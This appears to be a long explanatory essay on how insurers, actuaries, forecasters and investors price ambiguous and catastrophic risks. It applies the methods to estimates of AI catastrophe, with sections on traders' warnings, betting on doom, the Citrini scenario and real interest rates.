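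The effect was much larger in some versions. In one, reported in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), actuaries priced coverage for 100,000 computers with a 1% chance of all failing together. The expected loss was $1 per computer. The median price was $1.22 when the probability was clear and $11.11 when it was ambiguous, which would be the fair price for a probability of 11%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are unreliable.

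Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the form, and Hogarth and Kunreuther could classify the notes of 70. Of these, 20 charged the expected loss, and 30 calculated it but quoted a higher price without explaining the difference. Another 15 multiplied the expected loss by a factor for risk, and five used a formula based on how much losses vary. One actuary, pricing an ambiguous 1% chance of losing $100,000, divided the expected loss of $1,000 by 0.7 and rounded up to $1,450. For an ambiguous 65% chance, the same actuary divided by 0.8. Hogarth and Kunreuther found almost no guidance in the actuarial literature on how to choose such factors.

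Kunreuther and colleagues also report a survey of underwriters, who priced cover for a 1% chance that an underground storage tank would leak and cause a $1 million claim. The expected loss was $10,000.

| What was uncertain | Premium |
|---|---|
| Neither the probability nor the size of the claim | $17,500 |
| The size of the claim | $24,400 |
| The probability | $27,000 |
| Both | $32,300 |

In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability. If reinsurers thought they were missing an important fact, they tended to refuse at any price, since the customer might know it. An AI company that kept its safety tests secret could be refused cover for the same reason.

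### Vague forecasts and conflicting ones

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) compared two kinds of ambiguity. Its 80 participants worked for American insurers, and about two thirds were actuaries. They imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability of damage. In the clear version, both firms said 1%. In the vague version, both said between 0.5% and 2%. In the conflicting version, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%.

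Average premiums for one year's cover were 25% higher for vague forecasts than for clear ones, and 30% higher for conflicting ones. The difference between vague and conflicting forecasts was not statistically significant.

Reactions to disagreement depended on the hazard. For house fires, where insurers have plenty of data, 72% of participants found the conflicting forecasts unusual, and 44% agreed that at least one firm had not done its work very well. For hurricanes, the forecast participants most often found unusual was the clear one, and 52% were surprised to see two firms agree on a precise number.

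Simple averaging could explain much of the increase in premiums. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% for the clear version because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% (the square root of their product). But the ordinary average is 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $1,250 instead of $1,000. An insurer who used the ordinary average would charge 25% more than for the clear version, even with no dislike of ambiguity.

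| Forecast | Expected loss | Average premium | Multiple of expected loss | Median premium | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | $1,000 | $1,281 | 1.28 | $1,000 | 1.00 |
| Vague | $1,250 | $1,596 | 1.28 | $1,500 | 1.20 |
| Conflicting | $1,250 | $1,668 | 1.33 | $1,925 | 1.54 |

Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they wrongly put the higher expected loss at $1,125 and so overstated the remaining surcharge. With the correct figure, the surcharge almost disappears from the geometric means but is still visible in the medians. Hogarth and Kunreuther's experiment is better evidence that professionals dislike ambiguity, because it gave them the same best estimate in both versions.

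### Whether the surcharge is prudent

Charging more for ambiguity can be sensible even if the expected loss is the same. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 warranties with independent failures. If the probability of failure is known to be 1%, the firm expects 1,000 failures and will almost always have between 900 and 1,100. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the firm still expects 1,000 failures but will have either about 500 or about 1,500. Selling more warranties does not remove this uncertainty, so the firm needs more capital.

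*Ambiguity and insurance* bases a theory on that need for capital. It models an insurer that maximises profit while limiting its chance of ruin, and that considers the whole range of estimates of that chance. If doubts about a model lead such an insurer to hold another $50 million, and its investors want 8% a year on the money, its annual premiums have to rise by $4 million.

Competition is another reason for caution. Suppose the true probability of a loss is 1% and five insurers estimate it at 0.4%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Their estimates are right on average, but the customer will buy from the cheapest insurer, whose premium will cover only 40% of expected claims. Economists call this the winner's curse. Insurers can protect themselves by adding a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

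The argument that the surcharge is a bias rests on the version in which all the computers fail together, so the firm faces one large bet. A probability that is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% then gives the same 1% chance of loss as a known probability of 1%. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, ambiguity should not affect the price, but the actuaries charged about two thirds more when the probability was ambiguous. They also risked nothing by quoting too much, because they had no real customers to lose.

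Several people may also each add a surcharge for the same doubt. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an underwriter may not realise the actuary has already allowed for ambiguity. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25% in turn, the price would rise by about 95%.

Some surcharge is therefore justified, but its size seems fairly arbitrary. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) observe that insurers appear to use simple rules of thumb. *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making Under Ambiguity* proposes a more explicit method, in which analysts grade sets of probability estimates by their confidence in each set, and each insurer decides how cautious to be.

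### Credibility theory

Actuaries have a formal method for deciding how far to trust a small amount of experience, known as credibility theory. Hogarth and Kunreuther describe it as equivalent to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A common version is:

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

Z = n / (n + k)

The prior rate is what the actuary would assume without any experience of this customer, usually the average for similar customers. *n* is the amount of experience, and *k* is the amount at which experience and the prior count equally. Actuaries estimate *k* by comparing how much luck affects each customer's claims with how much customers really differ, and *k* is larger when luck matters more.

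Suppose a delivery company runs 50 vans for a year and has an accident rate of 20%, while similar companies average 10%. If *k* is 150 van-years, *Z* is 50/200, or 0.25, and the estimate is 12.5%. If the company still has a rate of 20% after 1,350 van-years, *Z* is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 19%.

A new van company has no experience, so *Z* is zero and the estimate is the prior, 10%. P(doom) is also only a prior, because nobody has experience of AI systems powerful enough to take control from humanity. But the van company's prior comes from other companies' records, while p(doom) rests on judgement, so nobody can calculate *k* for p(doom).

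One could count the four years since ChatGPT's release as experience without a catastrophe. With a prior of 1% a year and a *k* of 100 years, *Z* would be 4/104, or 3.8%, and the estimate would fall only to 0.96%. Even that may be too large a reduction if today's systems are a poor guide to much more powerful ones.

### Averaging forecasts that are far apart

If the estimate rests entirely on priors, the method used to combine the opinions behind it matters a great deal. Published p(doom) figures range from far below 1% to well above 50%. Suppose three forecasters give estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 50%.

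Arithmetic mean: (0.1% + 1% + 50%) / 3 = 17%

Geometric mean: cube root of (0.1% × 1% × 50%) = 1.7%

The geometric mean treats a forecast ten times too high and one ten times too low as errors of equal size. This makes it attractive when forecasters are all estimating the same small number and make errors of that kind. However, the geometric mean of the three chances of catastrophe is 1.7% and that of the three chances of avoiding it is 79%, and the two should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this and gives a 2.1% chance of catastrophe.

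Alex Bates used a geometric mean to argue for a low estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

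Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half the results were below 3%, and roughly 5% of them were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make the product small, and later answers can't raise it, since even an answer of 100% leaves it unchanged. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%.

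For setting a price, though, the arithmetic mean is the correct one. Suppose an insurer sells 3,000 policies that it cannot tell apart, of which 1,000 have a true claim probability of 0.1%, 1,000 have 1%, and 1,000 have 50%. It should expect 1 + 10 + 500 = 511 claims. Premiums based on the arithmetic mean would cover all of them, but premiums based on the geometric mean would cover only 51. An insurer with a single policy and those three probabilities as equally believable estimates faces the same expected loss per policy.

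Bates acknowledges that the simple average of the simulated results is much higher than 1.6% and close to the Future Fund's 15%. The objection about pricing does not undermine the essay's main claim that the spread of possible risks matters more than any average, but the 1.6% should not be used as betting odds or to set a premium.

The simulation may also misrepresent the spread. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, as Kokotajlo was in reviewing Carlsmith's report. The simulation loses this pattern because it picks each answer from a different person, so it produces fewer very high results. When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%.

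An insurer that uses the arithmetic mean must still decide how much weight each forecaster deserves. In the three-person example, the 50% forecast accounts for 98% of the sum of the forecasts. If the insurer gave that forecaster a weight of 1% instead of a third and divided the rest equally between the others, the mean would fall from 17% to about 1%. The insurer would therefore benefit from paying a lot for evidence about whether the most pessimistic forecaster was right.

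### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very low probability can be misleading even if only one expert has calculated it and nobody disagrees. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

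P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which is nearly all of the reader's total and about 1,000 times the report's figure.

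It is generous to assume that a scientific argument has only one chance in 1,000 of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Errors can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

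The main example concerns particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could turn the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. One analysis used this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

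Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given an error were even one in a million, this would add 3 in a billion to the total risk, more than the limit the physicists had calculated. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* had already warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the possible result is a global catastrophe.

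The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in part of the safety case. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion that the collider was safe held up despite the flawed argument, but nobody knew it would before they made the correction.

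The same reasoning limits how low a p(doom) can credibly be. Thorstad estimated 0.00002% in his review of Carlsmith's report. Someone who accepts his argument but allows a 5% chance that it is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, should estimate 0.25%, more than 10,000 times his figure.

Allowing for a flawed argument also weakens very confident predictions of doom. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall estimate falls to about 90%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises roughly tenfold, from 1% to about 10%. Moderate estimates change less. Under the same assumptions, a p(doom) of 10% becomes 9.5%.

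Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. Choosing the probability of disaster if the argument fails is a more serious difficulty, because that number has to come from outside the argument, and for AI it is again a matter of judgement. Several independent arguments for safety would help, because all of them would have to be wrong.

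The formula may also help explain how insurers price very unlikely losses. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a loss at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1 in 200. The combined probability is about 1 in 2,900, or about three and a half times the model's estimate. The actuaries Hogarth and Kunreuther studied charged about 1.4 times the expected loss when the probability of failure was 10%, but about twice when it was 0.1%.

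### Losses with no upper limit

Expected loss also depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of losing at least $1 billion. The table shows how much each range of larger losses adds to the expected annual loss under two assumptions.

| Size of loss | Probability falls tenfold when the loss grows tenfold | Probability falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
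| $1 billion to $10 billion | $23 million | $18 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $23 million | $1.8 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $23 million | $0.18 million |
| Everything larger | Unlimited | $0.02 million |

In the middle column, every tenfold increase in the loss adds another $23 million, and the total never stops growing.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this kind of problem arises when people have too little experience of extremes. He calls a distribution's tail fat if the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, an analyst who must estimate its spread from limited data should use one with a fat tail. On a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above average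 is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations above average is about 1 in 3,700, under the usual statistical assumptions.

Weitzman combines this with the idea that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. His "dismal theorem" shows that, under common economic assumptions, the expected benefit of having one more unit of wealth in reserve for a catastrophe becomes infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, because it seems to imply that society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

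Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite if the tail is thin enough or if the harm an outcome can do to human welfare is limited. Nordhaus accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis fails when the conditions hold. Weitzman (2011) writes that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

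Weitzman himself avoids the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on preventing the end of civilisation. The result depends heavily on that value. For human extinction, one person might count only the eight billion people alive today, while another also counts a trillion possible descendants. Their estimates of the loss would differ by a factor of about 126, whereas p(doom) estimates of 1% and 50% differ by a factor of 50.

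## Macro traders on AI catastrophe

Since 2025, several well-known macro traders and other investors have warned that AI could kill a large part of humanity, and some of them are still investing in it. Traders can't hedge against extinction the way they hedge against a stock market crash, because no trade would pay out afterward.

### Paul Tudor Jones and the conference vote

Paul Tudor Jones founded the hedge fund Tudor Investment and became famous for predicting and profiting from the 1987 crash. In 2025 he attended a private technology conference of 35 to 40 people, including one AI modeller from each of the four largest AI companies, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Market Bubbles*. In one session, attendees had to take sides on whether there is a 10% chance that AI will kill half of humanity in the next 20 years.

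Jones described the vote on CNBC on 6 May 2025. He said the "vast majority of the room" disagreed, according to excerpts in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. He thought 10% was reasonable, having recently heard Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%. He said all four modellers also agreed with the proposition. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* notes that he was vague about their reasons, though he mentioned "biohacking" and weapons.

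The story has changed a little as Jones has retold it. Seven weeks after the interview, Jones (2025), in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, repeated that four top developers had agreed but left out that everyone else had disagreed. On CNBC he had also said that one modeller expected the world to take the danger seriously only after an accident killed 50 to 100 million people. In an April 2026 podcast, he called this "pretty much the consensus answer".

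If Jones remembers correctly, four people who build leading AI models were willing to endorse a very grave warning in front of their peers. That is informative, but it is weak evidence for the 10% figure. Someone who believed 2% and someone who believed 40% could both reject the statement that the chance is 10%. People who vote by crossing a room can also see where others are standing, which may influence them. Even if the four had been a random sample of AI developers, a unanimous vote would be statistically compatible with only about half of all developers agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median estimate of 2% by 2050 for a less extreme disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

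Jones uses the 10% to argue for regulation, not to set a price. He told CNBC that he was no technology expert but had spent his life managing risk, and that markets were "irrelevant" to this subject. He called for talks with China on shared safety rules and a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated content. Watermarks would help people recognise fakes but would not stop an engineered virus, the danger one of the modellers described to him.

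In May 2026 Jones said he had bought more AI shares (investingLive, 2026). He expected the boom to last another year or two and warned of "breathtaking" corrections afterwards. He also said that 80% of those at a recent gathering of AI experts supported regulation, up from about 20% a year earlier (AESOP Academy, 2026). This was another show of hands, and the people in the room may have been different each year.

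Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he told Bloomberg that AI could wipe out humanity, McIntyre (2026) reports in *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*. Jensen argued that if people can build something smarter than themselves that pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically". He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic spread, and expected no action until AI starts killing people, according to Eastmoney's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026). Michael Burry, who made a fortune betting against American mortgages before 2008, hopes a market crash will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing their shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Big Short's Michael Burry Hopes Markets Crash to Stop 'Skynet IPO'* (2026).

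These investors are experts on markets, but their skill at judging crashes has not been tested on human extinction. Their trading methods are still useful for identifying which parts of the danger can be hedged financially.

### How traders prepare for a crash

The simplest protection is to keep each position small. After ten losses in a row, a trader who risks 1% of a fund on each trade still has 90% of the money, while one who risks 20% has 11%. Borrowing magnifies losses. A fund that borrows $300 million and adds $100 million of its own to buy shares loses all its own money if share prices fall by 25%. Jones blames excessive borrowing, often through derivatives, for most of the big crashes he has traded through.

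Traders can also insure against a crash with put options. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares and pays $1 million for one-year options to sell them all for $75 million. The options are worthless unless prices fall by more than 25%.

| Change in share prices | Fund without options | Fund with options |
|---|---|---|
| Up 8% | $108 million | $107 million |
| Down 20% | $80 million | $79 million |
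| Down 50% | $50 million | $74 million |

In the last case the options pay $25 million. If a 50% fall were the only kind of crash, $1 million would be a fair price if its yearly probability were 4%, or 1 in 25. A trader who put the chance at 1 in 10 would expect an average payout of $2.5 million a year and consider the options cheap. If the chance were 1 in 50, the average payout would be $500,000 a year, half of what the options cost.

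The trader therefore needs only a rough view of whether the true chance is above or below 4%. But a trader who is right can still lose money for a long time. If the true chance is 4% a year, there is a 44% chance of paying for 20 years without a crash.

Some protection fails just when people need it. Before the 1987 crash, many funds relied on "portfolio insurance", a plan to sell automatically as prices fell. When they fell, so many funds tried to sell at once that they pushed prices down further. An option is safer because its seller has already promised the price, though the seller must still be able to pay.

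### Whether crash protection pays

Option buyers usually lose money in the long run. Antti Ilmanen, of the investment firm AQR, reviewed returns across many markets in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012) and found that investors had generally profited from selling protection against crashes, not from buying it. For example, one fund that holds futures on the VIX, an index of expected swings in share prices, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the market panic of early 2020 only brought it back to its level of three and a half years earlier.

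Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, replied to Ilmanen in 2013 that a record of past returns can miss the rare losses that ruin sellers. The best-known evidence for his view is from March 2020, when the hedging firm Universa, which Taleb advises, reported a return of more than 3,600% on the money in its crash protection fund. The Californian pension fund CalPERS had ended its arrangement with Universa shortly before and missed a payout of more than $1 billion. CalPERS defended the decision, saying that such hedges cost too much and that other defensive investments better suited a fund of its size.

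That return applies only to the small amount a client spends on protection, and it comes from one very good month. But Universa's founder, Mark Spitznagel, argues that judging the options by themselves can also mislead. Suppose shares gain 8% a year for 24 years and then halve in the 25th. A fund that starts with $100 million ends with $317 million if it buys no options, and with $375 million if it spends 1% of its value each year on the options described above, even though those options only break even on average.

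The result depends heavily on the price, however. If the same options cost 2% a year, the fund ends with $296 million and would have done better without them. An investor can also reduce losses without paying a premium by owning fewer shares. Overall, the evidence suggests that permanent crash protection is usually overpriced but can be worth buying when it is cheap, though it is much easier to tell afterwards whether it was cheap. AQR and Universa sell competing ways of managing risk, so both have a financial interest in this debate.

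### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect AI to end the world should short the market. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. Cowen suspects that worried people who won't do this either don't fully believe their forecasts or haven't thought them through.

Cowen argues that short sellers could profit before an extinction, in reply to the objection that nobody would be alive to collect afterwards. If other investors gradually noticed the danger, prices would fall before the catastrophe, and a short seller could spend the profits or use them to try to prevent it. A short position would also make money in a serious AI disaster that most people survived. By this reasoning, short selling is a hedge for someone who already believes in the danger, and not doing it is the riskier choice.

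Timing is a bigger problem. Jones compared the market in October 2025 to October 1999, when the Nasdaq index doubled within months before collapsing, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who had sold $100,000 of the index short at the start of that rise would have been down about $100,000 at the peak. Brokers demand more money as losses grow, so many short sellers would have had to close their positions before the collapse.

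Put options limit the loss to the premium, but they expire, so a person who expects a catastrophe at some point in the next 20 years would have to keep buying new ones. The proposition Jones heard implies a probability of about 0.5% a year. Even if every such catastrophe began with a 50% crash, and the options still paid, that risk would add only about $130,000 a year to the average payout of the example's options, which cost $1 million. A person can therefore believe the proposition and still find the hedge too expensive.

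Share prices may also keep rising until a catastrophe happens. If AI companies become enormously profitable before anyone loses control of their systems, a pessimist would make money by owning their shares. Some people who worried early about powerful AI bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and made large gains. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), says extinction risk should lower share prices but faster growth might raise them. He thinks interest rates are a better guide to what markets expect from AI.

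Short selling pays only if prices fall while there is still time to use the money. If a pessimist sees a 30% chance of doom and thinks a market crash would come first in a third of those cases, the short position has a 10% chance of profiting from a crash that precedes doom. It may lose heavily in the other 90%. An investor who expects large moves but doesn't know their direction could instead buy options on both a rise and a fall, but would have to pay two premiums.

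Cowen's challenge is a fair test of sincerity for anyone who predicts a slow, visible decline into disaster, but a poor one for someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden loss of control.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Two people who disagree about doom can still bet on it if the pessimist gets the money in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

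It is effectively a 13-year loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. If *P* is the probability of doom by 2030 and *r* is the yearly return, after inflation, that either man could earn elsewhere, the bet is fair when:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − P)

With no return, *P* is 50%. With a return of 2% a year, $100 grows to $129 and *P* falls to about 35%, equivalent to a yearly hazard of 3.3%. Yudkowsky then expects to gain if he puts the chance of doom above 35%, and Caplan expects to gain if he puts it below.

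The bet does not prove that Yudkowsky's probability was so high. At a return of 5.5% a year, the break-even *P* falls to zero, so anyone whose alternative was borrowing at more than 5.5% above inflation could accept the terms even if they thought doom had no chance of happening. Caplan also has to consider the chance that Yudkowsky won't pay. If Caplan puts that chance at 10%, he should take the bet only if he thinks doom is less than 28% likely.

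The sum is too small for any of this to have mattered much to either man. A larger bet would be hard to arrange, because someone who lent a pessimist $1 million until 2030 would probably want security, such as a house or money in a locked account. But the pessimist gains only by spending the money before the catastrophe, and can't spend assets that are held as security.

### The Citrini scenario

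Investors behave differently when an AI disaster would hurt profits but leave people alive to trade. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah as if it were a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies losing sales replace even more workers to cut costs. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%, according to Fortune (2026). Mortgage defaults bring down parts of the financial system.

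The preface described the essay as a scenario to prepare readers for "potential left tail risks", meaning unusually bad outcomes. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, later put the scenario's probability at 10% to 15%, according to Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell about 1%. The Edge Singapore reports that DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all of which the essay mentioned, fell at least 6%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Dow Jones fell 1.7%, with the losses concentrated in the industries the scenario described.

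Other news makes it hard to say how much of this the essay caused. President Trump had just raised global tariffs to 15% (Trading Economics, *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*, 2026). IBM fell the most, by 13%, but Anthropic had announced that its AI could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. The pattern of losses among delivery and payment companies is better evidence of the essay's influence than the fall in the whole market.

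A trader can turn the fall into a rough probability. If the scenario would cut share prices by 38%, a 1% fall corresponds to investors raising its probability by 2.6 percentage points, or less if tariffs caused part of the fall. This is only the change in their view, since they may have already allowed for some such danger. If they had ignored it completely and then accepted van Geelen's 10% to 15%, prices should have dropped by about 4% to 6%.

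Commentators disagreed about whether the reaction made sense. DigitalToday reports that Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, was struck that investors who had shrugged off real bad news panicked over "literally a piece of fiction". Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that frightened thousands of Americans. Halperin took the reaction as a sign of how far ahead investors look, since a share's value depends on profits over the next 10 or 20 years. Investors could reasonably change their minds after reading a story with no new facts if it described a danger they had not considered.

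Economists were more critical of the story itself. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight that used current economic data. Halperin objected to the logic, arguing that everything an economy produces is income for somebody. If wages disappear while output grows, the money must go to company owners, who will spend or invest it, and either adds to demand.

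The scenario needs a reason why owners wouldn't spend or invest enough. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers who spend 90% of it to owners who spend 50%. Consumer spending falls by $40, and total demand falls too unless somebody borrows or invests the extra savings. The economist Alex Imas worked through several models in which AI could cause a slump, including one like this. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, thought all the models needed extreme assumptions, because governments would respond to mass unemployment, for instance by sending people money.

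These objections make a general collapse in spending seem less likely, but some companies in the essay could still suffer while the economy grows. DoorDash and American Express could lose much of their income if AI agents find customers a cheaper way to order food or make payments. An investor could sell those shares on Monday morning without deciding whether the rest of the essay was right.

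## What bond prices say about AI catastrophe

Interest rates may be a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI, because the prospects of great wealth and of extinction should both push rates up. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to become very rich or die soon have little reason to save. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more, and the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) rises.

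Inflation-linked government bonds make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yield, the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price, is close to a real interest rate. The US Treasury has sold such bonds, known as TIPS, since 1997.

### The formula for the real rate

Suppose a lender wants $102 next year in return for $100 today. If she learns that humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct by then, the borrower's promise is worth 1% less to her, so she asks for $102 / 0.99, or $103.03. The 1% chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

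The standard economic model combines this with the other reasons people save or spend:

r ≈ ρ + x + γg − ½γ²v

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to later), and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. Expected consumption growth is *g*, and *v* is its variance, which measures how uncertain that growth is. Risk aversion, *γ*, describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The last term reflects precautionary saving, the money people put aside in case the future turns out badly. Chow and colleagues combine *ρ* and *x* into a single term, which doesn't change the result.

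With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and certain growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Precautionary saving has little effect on the rate when growth is steady, but it lowers the rate by two percentage points when risk aversion is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The yield on a 30-year bond depends on the chance that extinction comes before the bond matures, spread over the 30 years:

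| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | About 1 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

If every investor agreed with Evan Hubinger that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, ten-year real yields would be about one percentage point higher than if every investor thought there was no such risk.

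The risk of a disaster with survivors lowers real interest rates, whereas extinction risk raises them, provided bonds still pay after the disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people lose half of their consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has lost half, so people save more to prepare, and the real rate falls by about one percentage point, enough to offset the effect of a 1% annual chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, the dollar is worth four times as much and the rate falls by about three points. Investors who feared both extinction and a severe but survivable AI disaster could therefore push yields down.

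### The evidence and the first conclusion

Chow and colleagues have better evidence that real interest rates are linked to growth than that they are linked to extinction risk. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, economies grew faster in the ten years after real yields were high. These ten-year periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. Across 89 countries with surveys of professional forecasters, real rates were also higher where the forecasters expected more growth.

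Nobody has a record of how the risk of extinction has changed, so it can't be compared with interest rates. In an earlier version of their argument, posted online in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish instead rely on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But investors would have to act on a disputed probability rather than a diagnosis that tells them roughly when they will die.

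Real rates were low when the argument first appeared. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect either explosive growth or a high risk of extinction in the next 30 to 50 years. In their view, either investors were right and transformative AI (AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's) was a long way off, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

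Others used low rates as evidence about AI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. A one-year rate is almost useless here because it covers only the next twelve months. The paper also cited a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which was more relevant.

### Where real rates stand now

Long real rates have since risen a lot. The 30-year real yield rose from a low of −0.44% in November 2021 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*) to an average of 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*) and 3.02% on 20 August 2026 (calculated by Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

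Inflation does not explain the recent rise in yields. Over the past year, the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.96 percentage points and the real (inflation-adjusted) yield by 1.06. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) likewise found that real rates accounted for most of the increase between late February and September.

Bond yields have risen 1.3 percentage points since 2022, but this may not mean that investors have started to take AI seriously. Extinction risk alone would explain the rise if investors now saw about a 12% chance of extinction within ten years. Growth alone would explain it if they expected the economy to grow 1.3 percentage points faster each year, assuming a risk aversion of 1.

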